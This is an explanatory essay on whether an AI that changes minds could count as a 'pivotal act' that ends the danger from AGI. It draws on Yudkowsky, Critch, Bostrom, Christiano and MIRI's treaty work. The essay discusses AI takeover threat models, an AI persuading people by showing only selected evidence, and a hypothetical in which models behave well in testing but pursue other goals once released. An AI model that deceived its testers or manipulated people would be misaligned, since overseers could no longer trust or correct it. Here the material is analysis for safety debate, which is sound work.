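# Whether changing minds with AI can count as a pivotal act

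## What a pivotal act is, and what it would mean to perform one by changing minds

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that ends the period in which somebody could destroy the world by building unsafe artificial general intelligence, or that makes a good long-term outcome drastically more likely. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the usual examples, an AI carries out an enormous engineering project. But an AI might also convince leaders, voters or scientists that nobody should build the dangerous systems, and development might then stop. People disagree about whether that would end the danger and whether an AI able to do it would be safe to run.

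Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Those who worry about AGI mostly do not expect it to stop at the human level. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger, points out that the width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run most AI). Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued about this with Yudkowsky on the chat service Discord in September 2021. Ngo was the more hopeful of the two. Yudkowsky guessed that less than five years would separate roughly human-level AGI from AGI that destroys the world if someone turns up its computing power, though he allowed that reality might surprise him.

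An aligned AI reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. A misaligned AI need not be malicious. The stock example is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into paperclips once it is powerful enough. A weak misaligned system does limited damage and its developers can correct it, but people fear a system too strong for anyone to correct. People still disagree about how hard alignment will be. Ngo thought that evidence from the preceding decade pointed towards an easier problem, and that developers might build AIs that understand the world better than people do but have much less drive to act in it. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, even if its makers describe the task as purely intellectual.

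The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build a misaligned AGI that destroys or disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a short entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, uses the phrase more broadly, for any time in which people could destroy civilisation, including by nuclear war. The argument about pivotal acts needs only the AGI sense. MIRI (2017) gave the phrase its place in a plan, in a fundraising document, by reasoning backwards from the future it wanted:

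- Humanity should make its largest decisions about the future without haste, which requires a stable period.
- A stable period requires that the acute risk period end first.
- To end it, MIRI expected that somebody would need a new "risk-mitigating technology".
- The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough was an AGI that carries out a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks.
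- That AGI should have the fewest capabilities that suffice, because every extra capability makes it harder to align.

Persuasion is not one of the steps in this plan. MIRI added that it saw other, less likely paths that deserved some of the world's resources. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky thought that in the best case only a very few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years, and that in that time one of them would have to do something that stopped all the later ones.

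### The definition and its guard

Yudkowsky set out the term "pivotal act" in 2015 in *Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. The page now reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". A more immediate working definition is an act that upsets the gameboard, so that the good side has either won or become far more likely to win. At first "pivotal" covered disasters too, and an AI that killed everyone counted as a pivotal event. This made even simple questions such as "What is the easiest pivotal act?" ambiguous, because the answer would be very different if destroying the world counted. In November 2021, a revision that Yudkowsky approved kept "pivotal act" for the good events and gave the bad ones the name "existential catastrophe".

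Arbital explains the threshold with a deck of cards. A few aces stand for superintelligences, and the many other cards stand for chess programs, voice assistants and every other AI product. Researchers keep dealing until they turn up a red ace (a good outcome) or a black ace (a catastrophe). A card that raises the share of red among the aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and neither is one that slows the dealing by 1%. Arbital doesn't specify where the threshold lies between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty. It defends judging actions by kind, arguing that nobody is likely to have solid numbers for the effect of each one.

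In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. This qualifies as a pivotal act even though the copies must still solve alignment and may fail. Each copy could do 10,000 years of thinking in one calendar year, while the default is a rushed race against every other laboratory. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not qualify. Arbital counts a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, though that is about as much as anyone could hope to win by political argument.

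Yudkowsky marked "pivotal act" as a guarded term. A companion page, *Guarded definition*, explains that someone who expects others to stretch a concept can reserve a word for the narrow version and ask everyone not to broaden it. In the page's example, Alice studies how people choose food in supermarkets. She argues that shoppers are part of nature, so their choices are natural selection, and a programme in evolutionary biology should therefore fund her. Bob and his colleagues start using "ecologically natural selection" instead, meaning birds breeding in the wild. The page describes it as an extreme discourtesy if Alice then claims that supermarkets are ecologically natural too.

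The worry behind the guard was about how money and effort would be spent. For example, a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity might offer grants for "AI safety", and a researcher might want to write about self-driving trucks and unemployment because she knows she can finish that paper. She can always argue that unemployment slows growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Even if every link held, the paper would be one small influence among many, and the world would be in as much danger as before. Advocates of AI persuasion face the same temptation, because better-informed voters are a good thing and it is easy to tell a story in which they lead to a treaty.

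People have not kept to the term's strict definition very well. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), a post on LessWrong, traces the term's spread to MIRI's publication of its 2021 conversations. It suggests that most people picked up the meaning from context without reading the definition, and that some had begun to apply the term to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. One commenter proposed dropping the term because it draws a sharp line through a continuum and encourages people to dream up heroic deeds, whereas engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence and seldom with one grand intervention. Another commenter answered that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions. The power-plant comparison is a reasonable argument for a different strategy, but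 not for calling a modest improvement pivotal.

### Burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act, which he says he does not advocate, is melting every GPU on Earth. In the 2021 conversation, he described building tiny machines that copy themselves in the open air and using them only for this purpose. He later shortened the example to "burn all GPUs". Developers need such chips to train AGI, so destroying them would prevent a second laboratory from building an unsafe system six months after the first.

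He chose "burn all GPUs" as his example because it has two properties that he thinks any real candidate would share. It is powerful, by his description mildly more so than the job requires, and it lies outside the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable proposals. He would not carry it out, because machines working across the whole open world would present far too many details to get right. He had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not say what it was, only that it is also outside the window. The example is still useful for judging gentler proposals, because one can ask whether they would stop the next developer as surely as the loss of every chip would.

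In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) argued against planning to perform a pivotal act. He said a laboratory that meant to burn everyone else's GPUs would frighten its rivals into racing and would need staff willing to violate property laws and national borders. He preferred that many institutions produce the same result together, which he called a pivotal process. As an example, he imagined states and companies each installing part of a network that shuts down any equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such acts are, and that Critch's alternative sounded milder because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer and what violence countries would face if they refused. His questions were about a plan for hardware, but they apply equally if the world is persuaded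 to stop, since somebody would still have to monitor the computers and deal with those who refuse.

### Three ways an AI might change minds

Persuasion here means changing what people believe or decide through argument, evidence or advice, without force. It differs from manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, though the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. An AI could try to persuade people in at least three settings, which differ in whom it must convince and how much that person must trust it.

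**An adviser to a head of government.** Suppose a president relies on an AI system for daily briefings, and a company asks her permission to train a model far larger than any before it. Over several weeks, the system explains the case against it, answers her and her ministers' objections, and drafts a treaty under which no country would allow such a training run. She is convinced. The system has changed only one person's mind, but she has an army and a diplomatic service behind her when she proposes the treaty to the other powers.

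A contributor to the online discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI would seldom need to lie to persuade people, because it could highlight many pieces of evidence and ignore others. A reply in the same discussion expresses less concern, comparing AIs to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases. Politicians trust these advisers too much or too little, yet democracies survive. The reply makes an exception for situations so strange that leaders can no longer follow the issues and have to defer. That exception seems important, because a government facing AGI for the first time could easily be in that position.

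In **mass conversation with the public**, the AI talks to tens of millions of voters, one at a time, and responds to each person's doubts. Public opinion shifts, candidates notice, and a new legislature bans the training of AGI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large study of what makes such systems persuasive, begins by noting that interactive dialogue, long a powerful way for one person to persuade another, is now available at a scale no human campaign could match. AI systems already have the basic ability to persuade people in conversation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reported on four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, both on policy issues and on how much to give to charity. Humans matched the AI only when the researchers artificially constrained it.

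Yudkowsky used this form as an example of something that falls short of a pivotal act. He imagined setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments about everything, and said that this would be "cool" but would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He said this in 2022, before anyone had run experiments on the scale that Clark reports. But his point was about what better arguments on Twitter would lead to, and making a chatbot more persuasive does not address that.

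**Evidence that convinces experts.** Suppose an AI that runs experiments discovers that a standard training method produces models which behave well in testing but pursue other goals after release. It writes up the result so that any laboratory can repeat the work within a week. Several laboratories do, and their chief scientists, who had thought the danger remote, tell their boards and governments that they were wrong. Because laboratories can check the result themselves, this case is the most attractive of the three for anyone who does not trust the AI.

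Some evidence suggests that AI persuades largely through facts. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI argues people out of conspiracy theories, varied the set-up in several ways. Roughly halving the length of the conversations made no detectable difference. Only preventing the AI from using facts credibly changed the result. However, the participants were members of the public, and an expert whose career is built on the opposite view may be harder to persuade.

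Arbital describes an extreme version of the idea. Engineers confine an untrusted AI so tightly that it can only prove theorems they have chosen in advance. A separate program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Nobody has found an obvious way to save the world with that knowledge, and according to Arbital, MIRI would make the device a high priority if somebody did. Yudkowsky likewise told Ngo that a pivotal act consisting only of proving theorems would at once become the obvious line of research. Unfortunately, evidence about misalignment is not a matter of proving theorems. Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that science is harder to make safe than mathematics partly because people have to understand and judge the results. He added that an AI doing science must form hypotheses about the real world and often has to plan experiments in it. The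 AI that convinces the chief scientists would need to do both, and the scientists would have to understand and judge its results.

Each of these cases raises the questions of whether changing opinion would end the danger and whether an AI that could do it would still be weak enough to be safe. The president, the voters and the scientists may all come to want AGI stopped while the chips and the knowledge of how to build it still exist. People have already argued for stopping without AI's help, and developers have carried on, so an AI that succeeded would have to do something those people could not. Yudkowsky denies that any weak system can perform a pivotal act, and he would expect that ability to make the AI dangerous.

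## The view that persuasion leaves the ability to build AGI in place

Yudkowsky concluded in 2022 that humanity can't simply choose not to build AGI, because the means of building it are already spread across the world and still spreading. If he is right, an AI that changed many minds would postpone the danger without ending it.

### From widespread chips to a single holdout

In its strongest form, the argument has five steps.

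1. Chips that can train AI are in many hands and many countries.
2. Researchers keep finding better methods and publishing them, and a better method gets the same ability out of fewer chips.
3. Building AGI therefore becomes cheaper each year, and weaker actors become able to do it with a smaller share of the world's computing power.
4. As the number of capable actors grows, it becomes likelier that at least one of them thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that it applies only to other people's systems.
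5. A misaligned AGI would kill everyone no matter who built it, so one such actor is enough.

Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He treated this as a time limit on solving alignment. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they extend the limit until weaker actors catch up. In his view, the limit would disappear only if progress in computer hardware and software both stopped completely worldwide.

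Progress in both chips and algorithms would have to stop, because either can make up for the other. Suppose that AGI needs a million of today's chips, and that the world stops improving chips but each year researchers still halve the number needed. After ten years, AGI would need only about a thousand chips, which many organisations could get. If the world instead stopped improving algorithms but kept improving chips, the computing power of those million chips would get cheaper until a mid-sized company could afford it.

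Yudkowsky also had a stock reply to proposals to use AI only for some task that sounds safe. He said that usually either the task takes a powerful mind that isn't safe, or performing it does nothing to prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He wrote that anyone who just wants an object that does nothing dangerous could use a sponge. He also complained that the leaders of some large laboratories, such as Facebook's, openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

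His example of GPT-4 arguing on Twitter is in the same category as the sponge. To protect anyone, the chatbot would have to get Facebook's researchers to read its arguments, accept them and give up paid work they enjoy. Yudkowsky added that even if somebody stopped Facebook, an open-source project might destroy the world a year later. A far more persuasive AI could perhaps persuade Facebook to stop, but an open-source project may have no director who could shut it down if persuaded.

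*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 chat with mostly anonymous participants, records how he expected AGI to spread. He expected DeepMind to build it first. Unless somebody stole the code at once, another company would follow in about a year, and he could imagine that company also having the sense not to turn up the power. Two years after that, the technology would start to reach Facebook, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another. He also imagined the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each stealing a copy. In that scenario, France passes its copy to three French companies and everybody dies, even though the Chinese and Russian governments had already reached the right opinion and decided not to run theirs.

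One participant objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, and that people building one just don't foresee the consequences. Yudkowsky replied that many of the current actors would happily build one because they think it would be neat or profitable and don't expect it to destroy the world. Both were describing people with mistaken beliefs, which persuasion can correct, so they disagreed only about how many people would have to be convinced, and how fast.

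In another exchange, Yudkowsky said the main obstacle was technical rather than social. He argued that even a handful of major governments could not prevent somebody else from building AGI between three months and two years later, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The participant answered that this sounded like a coordination problem on the scale of all humanity. Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that halted its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he thought Earth was never going to do that. The participant had a point, since Yudkowsky could call the problem technical only by ruling out the social solution as unrealistic.

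Yudkowsky was less pessimistic in the preface he added to the transcript. Critch had reminded him that people who think coordination is impossible won't attempt it. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them.

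### Public fear as a brake

One participant in the chat proposed something close to mass persuasion, which was to spread so much public fear of AI research that every project would become hard to run. Yudkowsky asked what this would achieve. It might bring three months of delay and use up a great deal of goodwill, or it might bring two years, but he didn't see the use of either if everyone died at the end. He added that if somebody did find a way to align AGI in the meantime, the public might be too frightened to let anyone use it.

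One participant objected that public hostility had surely slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Another objected that fear might block a good project but was far from certain to. Yudkowsky said he didn't want to dismiss the whole strategy, but he thought the genetics case was a warning, because the public's reaction ruled out good uses and drove the science into other countries. He expected officials to turn fear of AI into a reason for their own country to build AGI first. He also complained that nobody had described how the plan ends in victory, and he compared the plan to the reasoning "something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done".

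The atomic bomb is a partial precedent for the national race. Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, persuaded Albert Einstein of the danger, and the two wrote to President Roosevelt. After committee work and prodding from the British, the American government was convinced and set out to build an atomic bomb as quickly as possible. Many of the scientists justified their part by the danger of a German bomb, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. After the war many of them favoured international control of atomic energy, but by then their views had little influence. The parallel is imperfect because Szilard and Einstein were not asking Roosevelt to abstain, but convincing him that the technology was extremely dangerous led him to build it.

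Some of Yudkowsky's objections apply less to an AI that persuades by patient argument. People who run a scare campaign have little control over what the public concludes, but an AI that talks with each voter could explain why a national AGI project would be just as deadly as a private one. His question about the ending is harder to answer. The value of a delay depends largely on whether researchers use it to solve alignment, so a campaign to persuade the world needs some account of what happens during the pause.

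He did suggest some persuasion. National security officials might explain to their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it is as bad as a full nuclear launch. Somebody might also convince more AGI laboratories to stop publishing. He wasn't sure that either could be done in practice, worried that attempts could backfire, and said that none of it would save anyone without progress on alignment.

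### Bostrom on changing what people want

Bostrom asks a more general version of the question. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He considers four ways in which a civilisation could survive drawing one:

- restricting technological development
- changing people's motives
- policing so effective that it stops almost any individual in advance
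- global governance strong enough to make states cooperate

He calls the second of these "preference modification", and he thinks its value depends heavily on the kind of black ball.

Persuasion does worst in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would use it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, regardless of the consequences for themselves. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual. If the technology is so powerful that one of them could end civilisation, persuading everyone else would not prevent this. In some versions, it would take several hundred such people, each destroying a city, but Bostrom thinks that threshold would also be very easy to reach.

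He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from technologies of this kind by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many destructive people it would take. Suppose that the number could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely, and that a million such people exist. Reducing them to 500,000 saves the world only if the number required is between 500,000 and a million. That interval covers about 0.3 (log₁₀ 2) of the six factors of ten in the range, so the risk falls by 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5%. If the range spans three factors of ten and a thousand such people exist, the risk falls by 10%.

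The prospects are much better in "safe first strike", where a few states have a terrible weapon and whoever uses it first comes out ahead. Bostrom thinks it could help greatly if even a few powerful states became more peaceable. The scenario would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few governments is difficult, but he considers it easier than reforming nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

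In a third scenario, "worse global warming", the damage comes from many people each doing something slightly harmful for a small gain. Bostrom supposes that half the world would do it for a gain of 1% of their income. An enormous moral improvement might raise that threshold to 2%, but this would prevent disaster only if the gain were between 1% and 2%. He judges that preference modification could usefully support other measures but would give very partial protection by itself.

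In a note, Bostrom groups the race to build superintelligence with "safe first strike" scenarios. A leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. This is encouraging for persuasion, because only a few developers need to be convinced. Yudkowsky's argument implies that AGI won't stay in this category. As AGI becomes cheaper to build, the situation becomes more like "easy nukes", where a few unpersuaded people are again enough to cause a catastrophe.

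Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is the group of people who would blow up a city even if they were certain to be caught. Optimists about AGI are far more common, and they could build it without wanting to destroy anything. But an optimist who hopes to make money also cares about evidence, prison and losing the investment, so persuasion and deterrence should both work better on AGI developers than on would-be mass murderers.

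Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, has more faith than Bostrom in changing minds even where the danger comes from individuals. He replied to Bostrom with a proposal to shrink the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. This could save lives where the number of attackers matters, but it doesn't address the case in which one attacker is enough.

### Persuading 99% of 200 groups

Suppose that 200 groups are able to build AGI, and that an AI persuades 99% of them to stop, leaving two. Suppose also that each unpersuaded group has a 10% chance per year of building a misaligned AGI that destroys the world, independently of the others. With 200 unpersuaded groups, the chance of surviving one year is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. With two, it is 0.9², or 81%. But over ten years, the chance of survival with two groups falls to 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. Disaster becomes more likely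 than not after a little more than three years.

The delay shrinks if the number of capable groups grows. If it doubled every year and the AI kept persuading 99% of them, there would be 6,400 groups after five years, 64 of them unpersuaded. Bostrom makes the general point in another note that when many actors can each take some step independently, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number rises.

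If an AI has an independent 99% chance of persuading each group that could build AGI, its chance of persuading all of them is about 13% with 200 groups and about 95% with five. The number of groups therefore matters at least as much as how persuasive the AI is.

The example also leaves out anything that the 198 persuaded groups might do about the other two.

### What the persuaded can do about the rest

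This omission is the main weakness of the argument. Persuading a government, unlike persuading a blogger, may change who has chips as well as what someone believes, because a government can seize chips, close the factories that make them, cut off a data centre's electricity and arrest people who keep trying to build AGI. An AI that advises a president would therefore need to convince only her.

Bostrom allows for this in a note on preference modification. Even if making people slightly more benevolent didn't prevent disaster directly, he writes, it might lead them to support the stronger governance that would. Persuasion would then work through policing and treaties, which can also bind people who were not persuaded.

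Yudkowsky's own exception also allows for this. He said that joint restraint would lift the time limit if hardware and software progress halted everywhere, and governments are the most likely to order such a halt. Collecting the world's advanced chips would have much the same effect as the machines in his example, which melt every GPU. In 2022 he didn't expect governments to do this, but he gave no detailed argument that they couldn't, and he has since come to support an international treaty. Sceptics do have some evidence, such as governments' failure to end gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

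The answer works only if the persuaded are stronger than the holdouts and willing to use their strength. If the two remaining groups are start-ups in friendly countries, the police can quickly shut them down. If one of them is a nuclear-armed state, the others must either risk a nuclear war or let it continue, which is the choice Yudkowsky described. Even if every chip were confiscated, people would still know how to make them. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines a ruined civilisation that is in danger again as soon as it relearns how to make glass and electricity.

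### How many actors could build AGI

Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, so the best available guide to who could build it is who can train the most advanced systems now. A few companies have a large share of the most powerful AI chips, though Yudkowsky was right that GPUs in general are everywhere. According to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, the five developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

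The cost of keeping up with leading AI companies is rising quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Dror Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch's database to show that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the computing power behind leading models. This is close to Bostrom's more hopeful case, in which the attitudes of two superpowers could decide the outcome.

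Ownership of the chips is concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from such companies. All five owners are American, so the US government alone, if persuaded, would have a great deal of control over who can train which models.

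Other figures support Yudkowsky. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate implies that other users had the equivalent of more than eight million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million. Much of this capacity runs systems such as ad recommendation, but its owners could rent it to somebody training AGI. The share outside the leading laboratories may shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the industry as a whole.

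Less wealthy developers also stay close behind. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spends about ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies. Yet since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that this was slightly more than in October 2025. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months.

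Open weights are a particular problem for persuasion, because a company that releases a dangerous model and later changes its mind can't take the copies back. AISI explains that anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run and modify it, and Semafor adds that users can strip out its guardrails.

The number of actors at the frontier is also a poor guide to how many have passed any fixed level. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations. They came from a dozen developers, including Mistral in France, Huawei in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco. By then, xAI's Grok-3 had used more than twenty times as much computing power as GPT-4. The leading group stayed small because its members kept raising the amount of computing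 power needed to belong to it, while many others passed the level it had reached two years earlier.

If AGI becomes possible at some fixed level of computing power, it will probably follow the same course. At first only a few companies in one or two countries could build it, so an AI that persuaded all of them, or their governments, would stop everyone then able to build it. The four-month lag suggests that this period could be short. It might last longer if the leaders stopped, because they fund many of the experiments that show which ideas work, and their followers would have to fund their own.

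## The view that a durable political agreement is what ends the danger

Chips and published methods don't turn into AGI unless people decide to build it. Supporters of a political solution conclude that a lasting and enforced decision not to build AGI would end the danger, even if thousands of people still knew how to build it.

The definition of the acute risk period supports this view. If an agreement reliably prevented everyone from building a misaligned AGI, the period would be over, even though the knowledge and many of the chips would remain. A declaration that developers can ignore would not be enough. Somebody must be able to detect and stop a secret project, and must still be willing to do so after the leaders who signed the agreement have left office.

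### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) responded to Yudkowsky's pessimistic 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He wrote that the notion of a pivotal act performed with AI seemed misguided. He thought that aligned AI systems could shorten the period of risk through several contributions, none of which had to be decisive. They could speed up alignment research, convincingly demonstrate the danger of unaligned AI, and use up "free energy", his term for openings, such as insecure computers, that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

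Demonstrating the danger is a form of persuasion, like the case in which chief scientists repeat an AI's experiment and change their minds. Christiano thought researchers could study deceptive AI before any AI was able to take over. He also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check an AI's contributions to alignment research, arguing that in nearly every field it is much easier to check a result than to produce it. This is probably true of an experiment showing that one model deceives its testers. It is less clear how anyone would check whether much stronger models will do the same, which a minister deciding whether to halt an industry would want to know.

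Christiano's other objection was that many of Yudkowsky's examples require a laboratory to gain overwhelming power and then use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. A laboratory with that much power could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly governments would respond. He wrote that preferring this route to ordinary policy influence would require extreme confidence about the details of how governments work, and he saw no sign that Yudkowsky knew enough about them to justify that confidence.

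He granted that strict controls on computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but argued that they were still much more likely than survival was on Yudkowsky's own estimates. To take invented numbers, if Yudkowsky gave humanity a 1% chance of surviving and ordinary politics had a 5% chance of producing the controls, politics would probably fail but would still be the better bet, provided that the controls worked.

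Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a hard policy to achieve, because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019, he thought humanity had a 50% chance of meeting such a challenge, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his estimate. He also expected no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year. This weakens his case for demonstrations, since the convincing ones may come late. He stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so his reply is better evidence of where a well-informed critic disagrees with Yudkowsky than of Yudkowsky being wrong.

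### Whether the problem is political or technical

Some critics object more basically that pivotal acts treat a political problem as a technical one. A rule against building AGI restricts what people may do. A majority can agree on such a rule and enforce it against a minority, or a minority with overwhelming power can impose it on everyone else. A laboratory that melted the world's GPUs would be imposing the rule by force. Its machines would be a weapon even if they never hurt anyone, and people dislike having weapons pointed at them, whatever the stated purpose. If the countries of the world agreed to melt their GPUs, they would be enforcing a regulation, though by an unusual method.

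Defenders of pivotal acts answer that they want an AI that can do only one job, such as designing tiny machines, not an all-powerful ruler. They add that politics can be coercive too, since enforcing an agreement strict enough to stop people from training AGI on networks of home computers would require monitoring a great many homes.

The critics have the better argument about legitimacy. But a problem can be political and still not be solved by governments. Someone who thinks that governments won't agree in time can accept everything the critics say about the nature of the problem and still look for another way out. Evidence that governments might agree after all should change that person's mind, and something like this happened to Yudkowsky.

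### How Yudkowsky came to ask for a treaty

In September 2021, at the time of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky did not expect the world to coordinate, and he asked little of laboratories. He regarded the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing, which they do for status and higher pay. He wished DeepMind would let its researchers keep results secret and still be promoted, and he thought it futile to hope that everyone would act against their incentives.

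Eighteen months later, in March 2023, he demanded a worldwide shutdown in *Time* magazine. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause, which he thought far too short. He wanted governments to halt all new large training runs indefinitely, with no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces. They would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first hear of the danger, they say maybe nobody should build AGI. He wrote that this gave him a flash of hope, because it was a saner reaction than any he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to listen.

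In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, explained why the whole institute had changed course. Until 2023, MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution that used aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than in an international agreement, because an agreement was so obviously difficult. Then it lost confidence that anyone would find the technical solution in time, while its attempts to explain the danger went better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. The chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum in the Senate by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

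MIRI still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan looked worse. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt yet, Bourgon wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to impose a halt later. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. In a note to the update, one dissenter expected more from technical evidence aimed at government scientists, regulators and the heads of laboratories than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

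These events are some evidence of what persuasion can do, even without AI. Within a year, a few articles, interviews and public statements changed what senators were willing to discuss, but didn't stop anyone from training larger models.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes the book's thesis that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Because they think any group could cause this, Yudkowsky and Soares want an agreement covering every country.

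In April 2026, Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that partial measures against AI don't bring partial benefits. Preventing one coal-fired power station makes the world slightly less warm, he wrote, but shutting down 5% of AI research only delays everyone's death by less than 5% of the remaining time, because the other researchers carry on in parallel. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, he added, Google would replace him. When the sponsors of a proposed American ban on new data centres asked for Yudkowsky's opinion, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words might have had an effect.

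So he changed his mind about what to ask of governments, and became somewhat less certain that they would refuse. He also answered his own question about what a delay would be for. By 2024, according to Bourgon, he and Soares thought humanity should use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

Yudkowsky's view of the danger has hardly changed. He still thinks that alignment is far too hard for the people now working on it, and that a single holdout is enough to kill everyone. His opinion of what governments could achieve has also changed less than it seems. In 2021, he said that a handful of major governments couldn't prevent AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He now asks them to be willing to risk nuclear war. If North Korea, with around fifty nuclear bombs, built an unmonitored data centre from stolen chips,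 he would have the United States and China demand that it close and, if diplomacy failed, destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would reply with a nuclear strike, but he would want the attack to go ahead despite that possibility.

### What signatories would promise under MIRI's draft

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to the book, explains that members of both houses of Congress had asked which concrete proposals would help. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It has fifteen articles with a commentary on each, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses for general readers. The proposed ban is on superintelligence, but the drafters mean to stop development earlier, before anyone creates an AGI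 that could automate AI research.

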